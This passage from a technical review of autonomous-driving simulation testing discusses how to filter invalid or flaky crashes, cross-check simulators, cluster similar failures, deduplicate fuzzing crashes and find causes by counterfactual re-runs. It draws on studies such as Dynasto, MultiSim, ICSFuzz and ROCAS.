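These rules are so strict that Dynasto would discard every crash in the cut-in example, because the gaps there range from 10 to 60 m. But the other vehicle in that example holds its speed, so a car with the reaction time and brakes that the formula assumes would need only 10 × 0.2 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 12 m. That car could avoid all the crashes that depend on the low sun, which happen at gaps of 13.3 to 18.3 m. The safe distance allows for a leader that brakes to a halt, so it excludes many crashes in which the leader does not.

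The words "at any time" in the third rule also affect which crashes count as valid. Suppose the adversary accelerates behind the car, overtakes it, and brakes gently half a minute later at a safe distance. If the car then fails to brake and hits it, the rule as written still makes the crash invalid.

The labels determine the search's reward. At each step, the adversary gets (safe distance − actual distance)/safe distance if it is closer than the safe distance, and nothing otherwise. It gets 30 points for a valid crash. For an invalid crash, it loses a fifth of a point for every metre it was short of the safe distance when the unsafe manoeuvre began, so cutting in at 16 m when the safe distance is 61 m means losing 9 points.

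The search splits a budget of 4,000 tests into two steps. In the first 3,000, a deep Q-network learns to control the adversary. Both vehicles start at 25 m/s, and their positions vary little. The program records the adversary's actions in every valid crash. In the other 1,000 tests, a genetic algorithm picks one of these recordings and changes the starting positions, speeds, lanes and headings. The adversary repeats its recorded actions while the car under test reacts to the new situation, and the program again checks whether any crash is valid.

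Humeniuk and colleagues tested two driving controllers, repeated each experiment at least ten times, and counted valid crashes after removing near-duplicates. A genetic algorithm that fixed the adversary's actions in advance beat random actions. It also beat an earlier reinforcement-learning method, which was at a disadvantage because it was rewarded for every collision, not just valid ones. Reinforcement learning with the validity reward did better than all three. The full two-step search found 60–70% more valid crashes than this learner alone, according to the paper's summary, and about 78% more on the second controller, according to its detailed results.

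The genetic algorithm in the second step increased the number of crashes more than their variety. On the second controller, it produced 31% more valid crashes than random starting conditions did. But when the researchers grouped the crashes by sequence of events, the algorithm's crashes formed only about 10% more groups, a difference that was not statistically significant. The braking-system experiments showed a similar pattern.

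These experiments used HighwayEnv, a two-dimensional simulator, with a single adversary. The controllers were small networks that received the exact positions and speeds of both vehicles, so no crash could come from a sensor error. In denser traffic, a car might be able to avoid one vehicle only by hitting another, and rules for two vehicles can't be used to determine whether it could have avoided a crash altogether.

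### Failures that come and go

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails under the same settings. Fixing the seed of the random-number generator should make a simulator repeat a run exactly, but *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (several processes running at once) as possible sources of variation.

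Estimates of how many tests are flaky differ widely. About a third of the CARLA simulator scenarios studied in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) were potentially flaky, according to the summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failing test, and leaves those tests out of its dataset. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found that flaky results were common and trained classifiers to identify flaky tests with fewer reruns.

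Even modest flakiness can change a failure count. If 50 of 1,000 scenarios always fail, 200 fail in one run out of ten, and the rest always pass, running each scenario once will produce 70 failures on average, 20 of them from the flaky scenarios.

| Procedure | Expected failures |
|---|---|
| Run every scenario once | 70 |
| Run every scenario once, then rerun the failures and keep those that fail again | 52 |
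| Run every scenario five times and count any that fail at least once | 132 |
| Run every scenario five times and count only those that fail every time | 50 |

The car and the scenarios are the same in every row. Rerunning only the failed scenarios removes most of the chance failures, but it misses the 180 flaky scenarios that happened to pass the first time. A guided search can miss scenarios in the same way, since it may abandon a dangerous one after a single chance pass.

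The source of the variation also matters. If messages between the simulator and the driving software arrive late because the computer is busy, the failure may be irrelevant to the real car. If the driving software itself behaves inconsistently, the real car may too. Synchronous communication, which Zhong and colleagues used in their fusion tests, helps in finding causes but could hide a timing fault that a real car would have.

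### When the simulator is wrong

A failure that recurs on every run may still come from the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) gives the example of a 70 m road with three bends, where the same lane-keeping system stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in two others, Donkey and BeamNG.

The MultiSim method runs every test in two simulators during the search. A test is a road made of five segments, each with an angle and a length. MultiSim measures the car's greatest distance from the lane centre in each simulator. It searches for roads that differ from earlier ones and produce large, similar distances in both simulators. A run fails if the car goes more than 2.2 m from the lane centre.

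To check the results, Sorokin and colleagues sorted the failing roads into cells by sharpest curvature and number of bends, chose up to three roads from each cell, and ran each road five times in the third simulator. They called a failure valid only if the car failed all five times. This test is narrower than asking whether a competent system could have avoided the failure, so "confirmed" is a clearer term than "valid".

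On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were confirmed, against 47% for a search in one simulator. An earlier method, which runs a separate search in each of two simulators and then exchanges the results, reached 65%.

The comparison with single-simulator search is biased towards MultiSim, because MultiSim's failures have already occurred in two simulators and need confirmation from only one more, while a single-simulator failure needs confirmation from two. If each extra simulator independently confirmed 70% of failures, MultiSim would have a confirmation rate of 70% and the single-simulator search 49%, even if MultiSim's search were no better. These figures are very close to the published ones. The number of confirmed failures is a fairer measure, and by that measure the results are mixed. For DAVE-2, one of the three driving networks tested, searching in Udacity alone produced about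 as many confirmed failures as searching with the best pair of simulators.

The next table shows the results for searches in BeamNG and Donkey, with Udacity as the third simulator. In the version with a predictor, a classifier estimates the probability that the two simulators will disagree about a road, and the search skips the road if that probability is above 70%.

| Driving network | Share confirmed | Share confirmed, with predictor | Confirmed failures per search | Confirmed failures per search, with predictor |
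|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 98.5% | 92.9% | 23.0 | 25.3 |
| ViT | 98.1% | 97.9% | 15.5 | 15.8 |
| TCP | 25.9% | 44.3% | 4.1 | 8.3 |

The high rates for DAVE-2 and ViT may partly reflect the choice of Udacity to confirm the failures. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the simulated car could not steer as sharply in Udacity as in the other two simulators. Such a car will leave the lane on many difficult roads, so many failures will be confirmed whatever their cause. This can't be the whole explanation, because only about a quarter of TCP's failures were confirmed in Udacity. But TCP steered harder in bends than the other networks, which may have made up for the car's weaker steering. For TCP, the best pair was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80% of failures confirmed in Donkey.

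Agreement between simulators is evidence that a failure does not depend on one simulator's quirks, but it does not show that a real car would fail, because simulators can share the same simplifications. Udacity and Donkey, for example, both run on the Unity game engine and treat vehicles as rigid bodies.

A simulator can also hide a crash. In *ICSFuzz*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the collision detector in CARLA 0.9.13. In one run, the corner of a car hit a bicycle's rear wheel and knocked the bicycle over, but the detector did not register the collision. A setting that ignored the collision sensor had a similar effect on the random baseline in the MORLOT comparison.

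ICSFuzz starts with scenarios that are certain to end in a collision, such as a car at 20 m/s driving into the back of one at 10 m/s. It then changes the distance, speed and angle in small steps. After each run, it compares the collision detector's report with the three-dimensional bounding boxes around the two objects. If the boxes overlap by more than a set amount and the detector reported nothing, ICSFuzz records a missed collision.

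In 36 hours, ICSFuzz found 473 missed collisions of ten types, and CARLA's developers confirmed all the problems. Fu and colleagues added the same check to DriveFuzz, a search tool for driving systems, and it found 12 missed collisions of three types in the same time. ICSFuzz searched specifically for missed collisions, so its total does not show how common they are in ordinary testing. DriveFuzz's result suggests that they occur there too, but much less often.

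Missed collisions need a different remedy from false ones, because rerunning the recorded failures will not reveal a crash that the detector never recorded. Instead, every run can include a check for overlapping bounding boxes. These boxes only approximate an object's shape, and the box around a bicycle contains a lot of empty space, so an overlap with no reported collision is a reason to check the recording.

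### Strict filters and the test track

All these filters can discard rare but real behaviour. A rule that requires five failures out of five will keep a genuine weakness 59% of the time if it causes a crash in 90% of runs, and 3% of the time if it causes a crash in half of them. Sorokin and colleagues found that the roads MultiSim's predictor rejected lay between those that passed and those that failed, so it also discards some of the boundary scenarios most useful to an engineer.

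The best way to judge a filter would be to repeat simulated failures with a real car. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports a small test of this kind, using a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then went on. Three parameters set when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The researchers built a detailed copy of the test track in a simulator and ran 1,294 scenarios. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which happened in 2% of runs.

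The researchers chose seven scenarios to repeat on the track with a pedestrian dummy. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but were close to failures in the parameter space, and two had passed and had only safe scenarios around them.

| Scenario | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, first | 2.23 m | 2.06–6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
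| Failed, second | 1.91 m | 1.58–3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Near a failure, first | 4.05 m | 7.20–7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Near a failure, second | 4.78 m | 3.40–14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Near a failure, third | 5.85 m | 1.94–6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe, first | 5.45 m | 2.79–8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe, second | 5.95 m | 6.36–9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs of scenarios that had failed in simulation were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of scenarios that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe. The simulator was therefore a useful guide to which scenarios were dangerous, at least at this junction.

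Neither failing scenario was unsafe in every run on the track, so a rule that keeps only failures that recur every time would have discarded both, including the one in which the car hit the dummy. Some of the variation came from the experimental setup. The equipment couldn't start the dummy automatically after a set delay, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended, and GPS errors could shift the car's starting position.

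Fremont and colleagues also measured how much simulated runs vary. They simulated each of four track runs five times, using the actual timings from the track. The car's path changed between repeats even though the simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Averaged over the whole path, the track run differed from the simulations about 3.5 to 6 times as much as the simulations differed from each other. Repeating a simulation may therefore make a failure look more consistent, or a pass look safer, than it would be on a road.

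A failure can also recur for a different reason. In the run where Apollo hit the dummy, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the next run of the same scenario, the researchers attributed the unsafe behaviour to planning, because Apollo kept switching between giving way and going ahead. A filter that counts how often a scenario fails would treat these as one repeated failure.

Track evidence is scarce partly because collecting it takes a lot of time and labour. Setting up this experiment took about eight people half a day, and completing only about 25 runs took another half-day. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give an example of formal reasoning about how well simulated and real results agree, but describe it as only a first step.

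The track tests also revealed a danger that no filter on simulated failures could have caught, because it did not appear as a failure in simulation. In the simulated version of the third near-failure scenario, the centres of the car and the pedestrian stayed at least 5.85 m apart, farther than in one of the two scenarios chosen as safe. In the first track run of the same scenario, the distance fell to 1.94 m, a very near miss.

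## Grouping failures by resemblance

Even when every failure in a set is genuine, many of them may be the same crash with slightly different numbers. Suppose a guided search of the cut-in scenario keeps a crash with a gap of 12 m and the sun at 40°. It makes children by changing the gap by up to 1 m and the sun's elevation by up to 10°. Any gap below 13.3 m leads to a crash, so every child crashes. A hundred children add a hundred failures, but the engineer learns nothing new from them. A hundred random draws would produce about eight crashes, and on average one of them would happen only because the sun was low.

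Real searches stay close to earlier failures in the same way. In Dynasto, Humeniuk and colleagues use crossover that places children near their parents and mutation that makes small changes. Each test also replays the other vehicle's actions from an earlier crash. The search then favours the tests that ended in a crash.

Dynasto rejects a test that is too similar to an earlier one, but a 2.9 m difference in where the car under test starts is enough to make two tests distinct, even if nothing else differs. Different tests can also end in the same crash, so Humeniuk and colleagues compare the crashes as well. They describe each crash by the vehicles' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before impact, and discard crashes that are too similar. They set the threshold using about 100 scenarios that people had already judged similar or different.

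This still leaves about 200 crashes for each controller, so the next step is to group them. The tester chooses features that describe each failure, defines a distance between failures, and runs a clustering algorithm that puts nearby ones together. An engineer then watches a few recordings from each group instead of every recording. The groups depend on the chosen features and distance, including the units of each feature, just as a combined margin depends on its units.

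### The moment of the violation

*SCENORITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023) groups failures by what was happening when a violation began. It tests Apollo's planning software in scenarios with 10 to 30 other road users. For a collision, it records the car's position on the map, its speed, the side of the impact, and the other road user's type, size and speed. For other violations, it records the car's position and speed, how long the violation lasted and usually how severe it was.

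The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, starts a group wherever enough failures lie within a set distance of one another, then extends the group from neighbour to neighbour. The tester does not choose the number of groups, but the distance largely determines it. If crashes have gaps of 10 m, 11 m and so on up to 18 m, a distance of 1.5 m joins them all into one group, while 0.5 m joins none. Huai and colleagues used a published method to set the distance automatically.

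| Violation | Detected | Counted as unique |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 122 | 62 |
| Speeding | 1,088 | 208 |
| Unsafe lane change | 2,672 | 565 |
| Fast acceleration | 221 | 71 |
| Hard braking | 1,514 | 240 |
| Total | 5,617 | 1,146 |

The total of 1,146 is the sum over 20 runs, five on each of four maps, so a violation that appears in all five runs on a map counts five times.

Using map position as a feature can also split one fault into many groups. In one crash, Apollo drove into the back of a slow vehicle because its prediction module forecast that the vehicle would leave the road. If the same error occurred on another street, the crash would probably form a new group. But position is useful when the fault is in the map. Huai and colleagues found places where Apollo stopped and never moved again, traced the problem to the map data, and submitted a correction that Apollo's developers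 accepted.

To check the groups, three of the researchers independently examined 10 of the study's 30 runs, which included runs of two competing tools. They compared the features of the violations in each group and replayed the scenarios. This is reasonable evidence that the violations in each group resemble one another. But the researchers judged similarity by the same features as the algorithm, and they did not compare the groups with a list of known faults.

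### The order of events

Two crashes can involve the same sequence of events at different speeds and in different places, so Humeniuk and colleagues group failures by that sequence. At each time step, a program checks for events such as a cut-in or braking and records a number. For example, it records 6 if the other vehicle cuts in, 7 if that vehicle slows down ahead in the same lane, 999 if the vehicles collide, and 0 if none of the events it checks for occurs.

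The distance between two crashes is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. The table compares three hypothetical crashes with crash A.

| Crash | Sequence | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|
| A: cut-in, then braking | 0 0 0 6 0 0 7 7 999 | 0 |
| B: the same events, one step earlier | 0 0 6 0 0 7 7 999 | 1 |
| C: cut-in without braking | 0 0 0 6 0 0 0 0 999 | 2 |
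| D: the same events as A, five steps later | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 6 0 0 7 7 999 | 5 |

Crash D has the same events as crash A, but crash C is closer to A even though the other vehicle never brakes in C. The distance therefore depends on when events occur as well as which events occur.

The program then builds a graph that links each crash to its k nearest neighbours. A link has weight 1/(1 + distance), so the link between A and B has weight 0.5, and one between A and D would have weight 0.17. The Leiden algorithm looks for communities, which are sets of crashes whose links to each other have much more total weight than random links would produce.

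Leiden puts every crash in a group, whereas methods like DBSCAN can leave many outliers for someone to inspect by hand. Grouping every crash saves work but can hide a rare failure, because a crash unlike any other is still linked to its k nearest neighbours and may end up in a group where nobody watches its recording.

The algorithm determines the number of groups, but Humeniuk and colleagues chose its number of neighbours and distance measure so that it would reproduce seven groups in a labelled set of about 100 scenarios. If the people who labelled that set had divided it into more groups, the final number would probably have been higher.

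With these settings, the roughly 200 crashes for each controller formed about 12 groups. The researchers then watched recordings from representative groups and described five patterns:

- The car changes lanes into a vehicle beside it.
- It fails to brake when the vehicle ahead slows down.
- It cuts in too closely, and the vehicle behind hits it.
- It copies the other vehicle's lane change and hits its side.
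- It moves to avoid the other vehicle, then changes lanes into it. (Only one of the controllers did this.)

They also sorted the main patterns into two broader kinds, unsafe sideways movement and inadequate braking. The same crashes can therefore count as about 12, five or two kinds of failure, depending on the level of detail. The recordings confirmed that the controllers drove unsafely. However, the controllers were trained neural networks with no list of known faults, so nobody could check whether each group had its own cause.

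### Rules that separate failures from safe runs

Clustering only the failures can group them by features that are just as common in safe runs. A decision tree avoids this by looking for rules that distinguish the two. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, built trees whose rules can describe events over time, such as "at some point, an advisory is active and the pilot is responding". A grammar defines which rules are possible, and genetic programming, an evolutionary search over expressions, looks for the rule with the lowest value of

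f = w₁ × impurity + w₂ × length of the rule.

Impurity is low when each side of the split contains mostly failures or mostly safe runs. If a share p of the runs on one side fail, that side contributes 2p(1 − p). The second term favours short rules, which are easier to read. After each split, the program repeats the search on both sides.

In 1,000 random cut-ins, about 77 crash. The rule "the gap is below 13.3 m" isolates 67 of the crashes with no safe runs among them, leaving 10 crashes in the other 933 runs. Its impurity is about 0.02. The rule "the sun is below 9°" has an impurity of about 0.40, because both sides of its split contain crashes and safe runs. The tree therefore splits on the gap first. Among the other 933 runs, the rule "the sun is below 9° and the gap is below 18.3 m" picks out the remaining 10 crashes. The two groups match the two causes here, but only because the recordings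 include the sun's elevation.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 simulated encounters between two aircraft with a prototype of ACAS X, 863 of which ended in a near mid-air collision. Each recording contained 77 quantities, measured once a second for 50 seconds. The researchers limited the tree to four levels of rules, which allows at most 2⁴ = 16 groups. The tree they describe had all 16, including six collision groups.

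One collision group contained only two encounters, in which an aircraft suddenly climbed or descended towards the other about five seconds before the near miss. Lee and colleagues doubt that any reasonable system could have prevented these cases. In another group, the aircraft crossed in altitude early on and seemed to be separating, so ACAS X gave no advisory, but they then turned back towards each other. A third group contained encounters like the one from adaptive stress testing, in which the aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot responded.

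These descriptions are specific enough for an engineer to investigate, and the results informed the development of ACAS X. Lee and colleagues also tested the trees on encounters kept out of training. The trees classified about 91% correctly, averaged over collisions and safe encounters. The rules therefore predict collisions, but each group may still have more than one cause. The training data labelled each encounter only as a collision or not, so a rule could describe something that often accompanies a fault without causing the collision.

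### When similar crashes have different causes

The cut-in example shows how grouping by resemblance can go wrong. One crash starts with a gap of 11 m and the sun at 50°, and another with a gap of 16 m and the sun at 5°.

| | High sun | Low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Starting gap | 11 m | 16 m |
| Reaction time | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Gap when braking starts | 6 m | 6 m |
| Margin | −2.3 m | −2.3 m |
| Closing speed at impact | 5.3 m/s | 5.3 m/s |
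| Would a higher sun prevent it? | No | Yes |

The vehicles' speeds and the distance between them are identical across the crashes for the last 1.3 seconds. A program that compares only that part of the recordings will treat the crashes as duplicates. If it keeps only the crash with the high sun, the engineer loses the evidence of the sensor fault.

The same fault can also produce crashes that look different. In one scenario, the sun is low, the gap is 13.4 m, and the car hits a lorry with a closing speed of 7.7 m/s. In another, on a different road, the sun is also low, the gap is 18.2 m, and the car touches a motorcycle at 1.3 m/s. A prompt reaction would have prevented both crashes, but Huai and colleagues' features would probably separate them because they differ in location, speed, and the type and size of the other vehicle.

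Adding the car's reaction time as a feature would help with both pairs. But the tester would first have to suspect that reaction time matters, and other faults would need other features. Even repeated runs of one scenario can fail for different reasons, as happened in Fremont and colleagues' track tests.

### Software crashes with known bugs

Software fuzzing offers a way to measure how often such mistakes happen. A fuzzer repeatedly changes a program's input to find inputs that crash it, and like a guided scenario search, it produces many near-copies. Unlike most driving studies, fuzzing studies can often identify the bug behind each crash from later fixes to the program. If a fix corrects only one bug and stops two inputs from crashing the program, both inputs reveal the same bug.

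Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, applied this test to 57,142 crashing inputs for cxxfilt, a tool that decodes names in compiled C++ programs. They built 812 later versions of the tool and ran every input on every version. They also inspected each change that stopped a crash and split one that contained several fixes. They found that nine bugs explained nearly all the crashes.

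They then compared this result with two common shortcuts for removing duplicates. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, treats a crash as unique if the program follows a path between two pieces of code that no earlier crash followed, or misses one that all earlier crashes followed. This rule gave 57,044 unique crashes for the nine bugs, or about 6,300 per bug. Part of the excess arises because AFL applied the rule separately in each 24-hour run, while the total combines all the runs.

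The other shortcut uses the call stack, the list of functions that were active when the program crashed. A stack hash turns the most recent entries, three in this experiment, into an identifier. This produced 595 hashes for nine bugs, about 66 times the actual number. About 16% of the hashes also merged different bugs. The table shows six of the nine bugs.

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes shared with other bugs |
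|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Bug G had no hash of its own, so a tester who kept one input per hash could have discarded both inputs that revealed it and still had far too many inputs left.

Changing the number of stack entries in the hash replaces one kind of error with another. In an example from Klees and colleagues, a faulty function damages some text, and the program crashes two calls later. Two other functions can call the faulty one. Hashing three entries correctly identifies one bug, but hashing five includes the callers and counts it as two. Hashing two leaves out the faulty function, so it could merge this bug with a different one that damages the same text. Choosing how many seconds to compare at the end of a driving recording is similar, since a short section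 may leave out the cause, while a long one includes irrelevant differences.

Crash counts were also a poor guide to which fuzzer found more bugs. AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, produced many more "unique" crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but it found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.066). Every run found bugs B, D and E, which accounted for 98% of the crashing inputs, but no run found all nine bugs.

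These figures come from one program, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether others show the same pattern. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes tools that compute both a coarse hash from function names and a finer one that adds line numbers, since neither works well every time. AFL's rule tends to overcount, so *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) uses the complete call stack instead. For one program, guetzli, this gives 264 distinct crashes for the fuzzer AFL++ and 8 for AFL. The paper treats distinct stacks as distinct bugs, but complete stacks can split one bug into many, so the real difference may be much smaller. The paper also warns that the method fails on stack overflows, which corrupt the call stack.

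*FuzzerAid* (2022) groups crashes by "fault signatures" and, like Klees and colleagues, checks the groups against developers' fixes. Its test set contains at most 250 crashes from each bug. This limit stops common bugs from dominating the score but makes the test less like a real fuzzing run, where a rare bug may cause only two of tens of thousands of crashes.

### Grouping with language models

Language models can compare failure reports without a hand-written distance formula. *GPTrace* (2025) uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text, to find duplicates among call stacks and memory-error reports. The researchers evaluated it on a benchmark of 341,952 crashing inputs from 14 programs, labelled with 54 underlying bugs. They gave the files neutral names because the original names sometimes appeared in the call stacks and could have revealed the answer to the model.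 Crashes for four of the bugs did not recur, which left 50 bugs.

The researchers had to correct even these labels, removing an ambiguous one and merging others that referred to the same bug. But a benchmark like this can test whether a group corresponds to a bug, which the driving studies above could not do. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) separately evaluates how well a method finds earlier reports of the same crash and how well it recognises a new crash. Recognising new crashes matters for rare bugs, because a method that is good at finding matches may also match a new bug to an old one.

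*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to help create categories of causes for driving failures. Experts wrote ten explanations for each of 27 failures of a driving network and chose the best three by anonymous vote. GPT-4o extracted keywords from these explanations, and merging similar terms left 32. The researchers chose three clusters after inspecting a tree diagram of the similarities between keywords, and GPT-4o named them "foreground", "background" and "weather". A vision-language model uses camera images and the planned path to assign new failures to these categories, then writes a more detailed explanation.

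Three categories are too few to separate most faults. A late reaction to a cut-in and a failure to notice a pedestrian could both fall under "foreground". The categories also come from similarities between the experts' words, so they depend on what the experts thought had gone wrong.

Ma and colleagues checked the model's explanations by measuring how close they were in meaning to the experts' explanations. The average distance fell from 4.72 with a single question to 3.49 when the model was asked for the category first and the details afterwards. A smaller distance means closer agreement with the experts, who could also be wrong. In a published example, the experts and both versions of the model blame a collision partly on a slippery road. But the study defines a failure by comparing the car's planned path with the positions of other objects. No car drives the planned path, so poor tyre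 grip could not have caused the failure, although rain might have affected the camera images.

The explanations were still useful for choosing training data. When Ma and colleagues retrained the network on generated videos without using the explanations, its average collision rate was 0.31%. When they used the explanations to decide which videos to generate, the rate fell to 0.19%. But to find out whether an explanation is correct, they would have to change the suspected cause and rerun the failure.

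## Finding causes by re-running failures with one thing changed

An engineer who suspects that a low sun caused a crash can re-run the scenario with a higher sun and everything else unchanged. If the car now stops in time, the crash would not have happened but for the low sun, so the low sun was a cause. This is the but-for test, and the repeated run is a counterfactual re-run. FusED used this kind of test when it swapped the sensor-fusion rule.

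The test works only if an unchanged re-run would crash again. Suppose a crash recurs in 80% of unchanged re-runs. A change with no effect then has a one-in-five chance of appearing to prevent it. An engineer who tries ten such changes, once each, has an 89% chance of mistaking at least one for a cause. Fixed random seeds and synchronous messages reduce the problem. If some variation remains, the engineer can repeat each changed run. An irrelevant change would appear to prevent the crash five times in a row only 0.03% of the time, but each test then requires five simulations.

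The replacement also has to be plausible. If the car never sets off in the re-run, it avoids the crash, but this doesn't help explain why the original crash happened. The car should drive as it did in the original run until shortly before the failure. The result is also more useful if the replacement is something a real car could have.

### Two repairs for the cut-in

The car in the cut-in example has two weaknesses. It takes 1.0 s to react when the sun is below 9°, and it brakes at only 6 m/s², although a car with good tyres on a dry road can reach about 9 m/s². An engineer could repair the detection, so that the car always reacts in 0.5 s, or the braking, or both. With a reaction time t and braking b, the gap the car needs is

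10t + 10²/(2b).

Under a low sun, this distance is 18.3 m without repairs, 13.3 m with timely detection, 15.6 m with harder braking and 10.6 m with both. The table gives the safety margins for four crashes, each re-run with every combination of repairs.

| Sun | Gap | No repair | Timely detection | Harder braking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 m | −2.3 m | 2.7 m | 0.4 m | 5.4 m |
| Low | 14 m | −4.3 m | 0.7 m | −1.6 m | 3.4 m |
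| Low | 12 m | −6.3 m | −1.3 m | −3.6 m | 1.4 m |
| High | 12 m | −1.3 m | −1.3 m | 1.4 m | 1.4 m |

At 14 m, only timely detection prevents the crash, so late detection is a cause and weak braking is not. At 16 m, correcting either the detection or the braking prevents the crash, so each weakness passes the but-for test and the two are joint causes.

With a 12 m gap and a low sun, the car needs both earlier detection and harder braking to avoid a crash. The crash is overdetermined, meaning that either late detection or weak braking would cause it without the other. An engineer who changes one element at a time will find no cause, because the car still crashes in both re-runs. With the same gap and a high sun, detection is already timely, so harder braking alone prevents the crash.

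These patterns can separate crashes that look alike. Two of the earlier crashes were identical for the last 1.3 seconds, but timely detection prevents the one at 16 m under a low sun and not the one at 11 m under a high sun. Timely detection also links crashes that look different, such as the earlier collisions with a lorry and a motorcycle, because it prevents both.

Giving each crash a single label loses much of this information. About 77 of 1,000 random cut-ins crash. Of these, about 50 can be prevented only by harder braking, 4 only by timely detection, 6 by either one alone, and 6 only by both together. The other 11 happen even with both repairs. A program that labels each crash with the first repair that works attributes 4 crashes to late detection if it tries braking first, and 10 if it tries detection first. But late detection played a part in about 16 of the crashes that the repairs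 can prevent.

### Testing sets of causes

A program has to change several elements together to find the causes of an overdetermined crash, which would still happen if any one of its causes were removed. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, distinguish two kinds of explanation. A sufficient explanation is a set of elements that reproduces the failure when all other elements are removed. A necessary explanation is a set whose removal prevents the failure. Both must be minimal, meaning no smaller part of the set has the same effect.

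In their example, a neural network steers a car along a track with obstacles, and the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although they could not cause it by themselves. To generate more examples of the failure, an engineer should keep a sufficient set, such as 3, 5 and 6, and vary the rest of the scene, but preventing the failure requires a necessary set, such as 1 and 3.

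An element's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it, or 0 if there is none. In the low-sun cut-in at 16 m, late detection and weak braking each have a responsibility of 1. At 14 m, late detection has 1 and weak braking has 0, and at 12 m each has ½. A single label would not show these differences.

The number of possible sets doubles with each added element. With 19 obstacles, one of them fixed because the car hit it, there are 262,144. Yaacov and colleagues' program first tries 50 random changes to estimate each obstacle's responsibility. It then removes obstacles in order of responsibility until the outcome changes, and puts back any that didn't need to be removed. On tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles, this took between 52 and 2,305 simulations, compared with between 159 and 3,169 for trying sets in order of size. The difference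 was small on some tracks, including one where it was 16 simulations out of 340.

The program counts a failure as prevented if the car no longer fails in the same way. Hitting obstacle 6 would count as prevented even if the car avoided it and hit obstacle 4 instead, so a necessary explanation does not guarantee a safe run. The explanation also consists of obstacles on the track rather than a fault in the network that steers the car.

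### Changing the traffic, then the software

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool of the same name that looks for both the object that triggered an accident and the software setting that allowed it. The tool replays the accident in a simulator and searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents it. It then restores the surroundings and searches for the smallest change to the software's settings that also prevents the accident. Both searches favour changes that leave the movements before the accident almost the same.

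In one accident, the open-source driving system LAV stopped in the middle of a roundabout. Removing a red truck ahead prevented the stop. The truck looked a little like a red traffic light, so LAV's network put the probability that the car should brake at about 0.2, above LAV's braking threshold of 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop, but raising the maximum speed did not.

Apollo has 1,114 settings, too many to search at random. ROCAS narrows the search by comparing the messages between Apollo's modules in the accident with those in the accident-free run. In one type of accident, Apollo treated a slowly moving car as stationary and hit it. The two runs' prediction messages diverged at 4.5 s, their planning messages at 7.0 s, and their control messages at 7.1 s, when the accident happened. ROCAS therefore searched only the prediction module's settings, and found the setting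 for the speed below which Apollo treats an object as stationary. The choice of module depends on a rule that connects two divergences only if they are at most 3 seconds apart. With a limit of 2 seconds, ROCAS would have picked the planning module from the same data.

Feng and colleagues started with 184 confirmed cases from earlier studies. They kept the 144 that ended in a collision or emergency braking and could be triggered by outside traffic or objects, then sorted them into 12 types. ROCAS identified the responsible setting for 10 of the 12 types, which contain 137 of the 144 cases. But three types account for 116 cases, and the detailed results list one pair of changes per type, so 10 out of 12 is a better measure of the range of faults ROCAS can explain than 137 out of 144.

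ROCAS could not explain the other two types because it searches over existing settings, and in both types the driving software lacked a function it needed. In four accidents, other vehicles hit a stationary Apollo car from the side or from behind. Moving the other vehicle prevented the crash, but no change of settings did, because Apollo had no function for avoiding such collisions. In the other three, LAV had no feasible route to its destination and no fallback for this situation, and it hit a kerb or vegetation.

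Searching the settings took 76% of the running time, compared with 16% for searching the surroundings. Without the comparison of messages to narrow it down, the settings search found no responsible setting within 12 hours.

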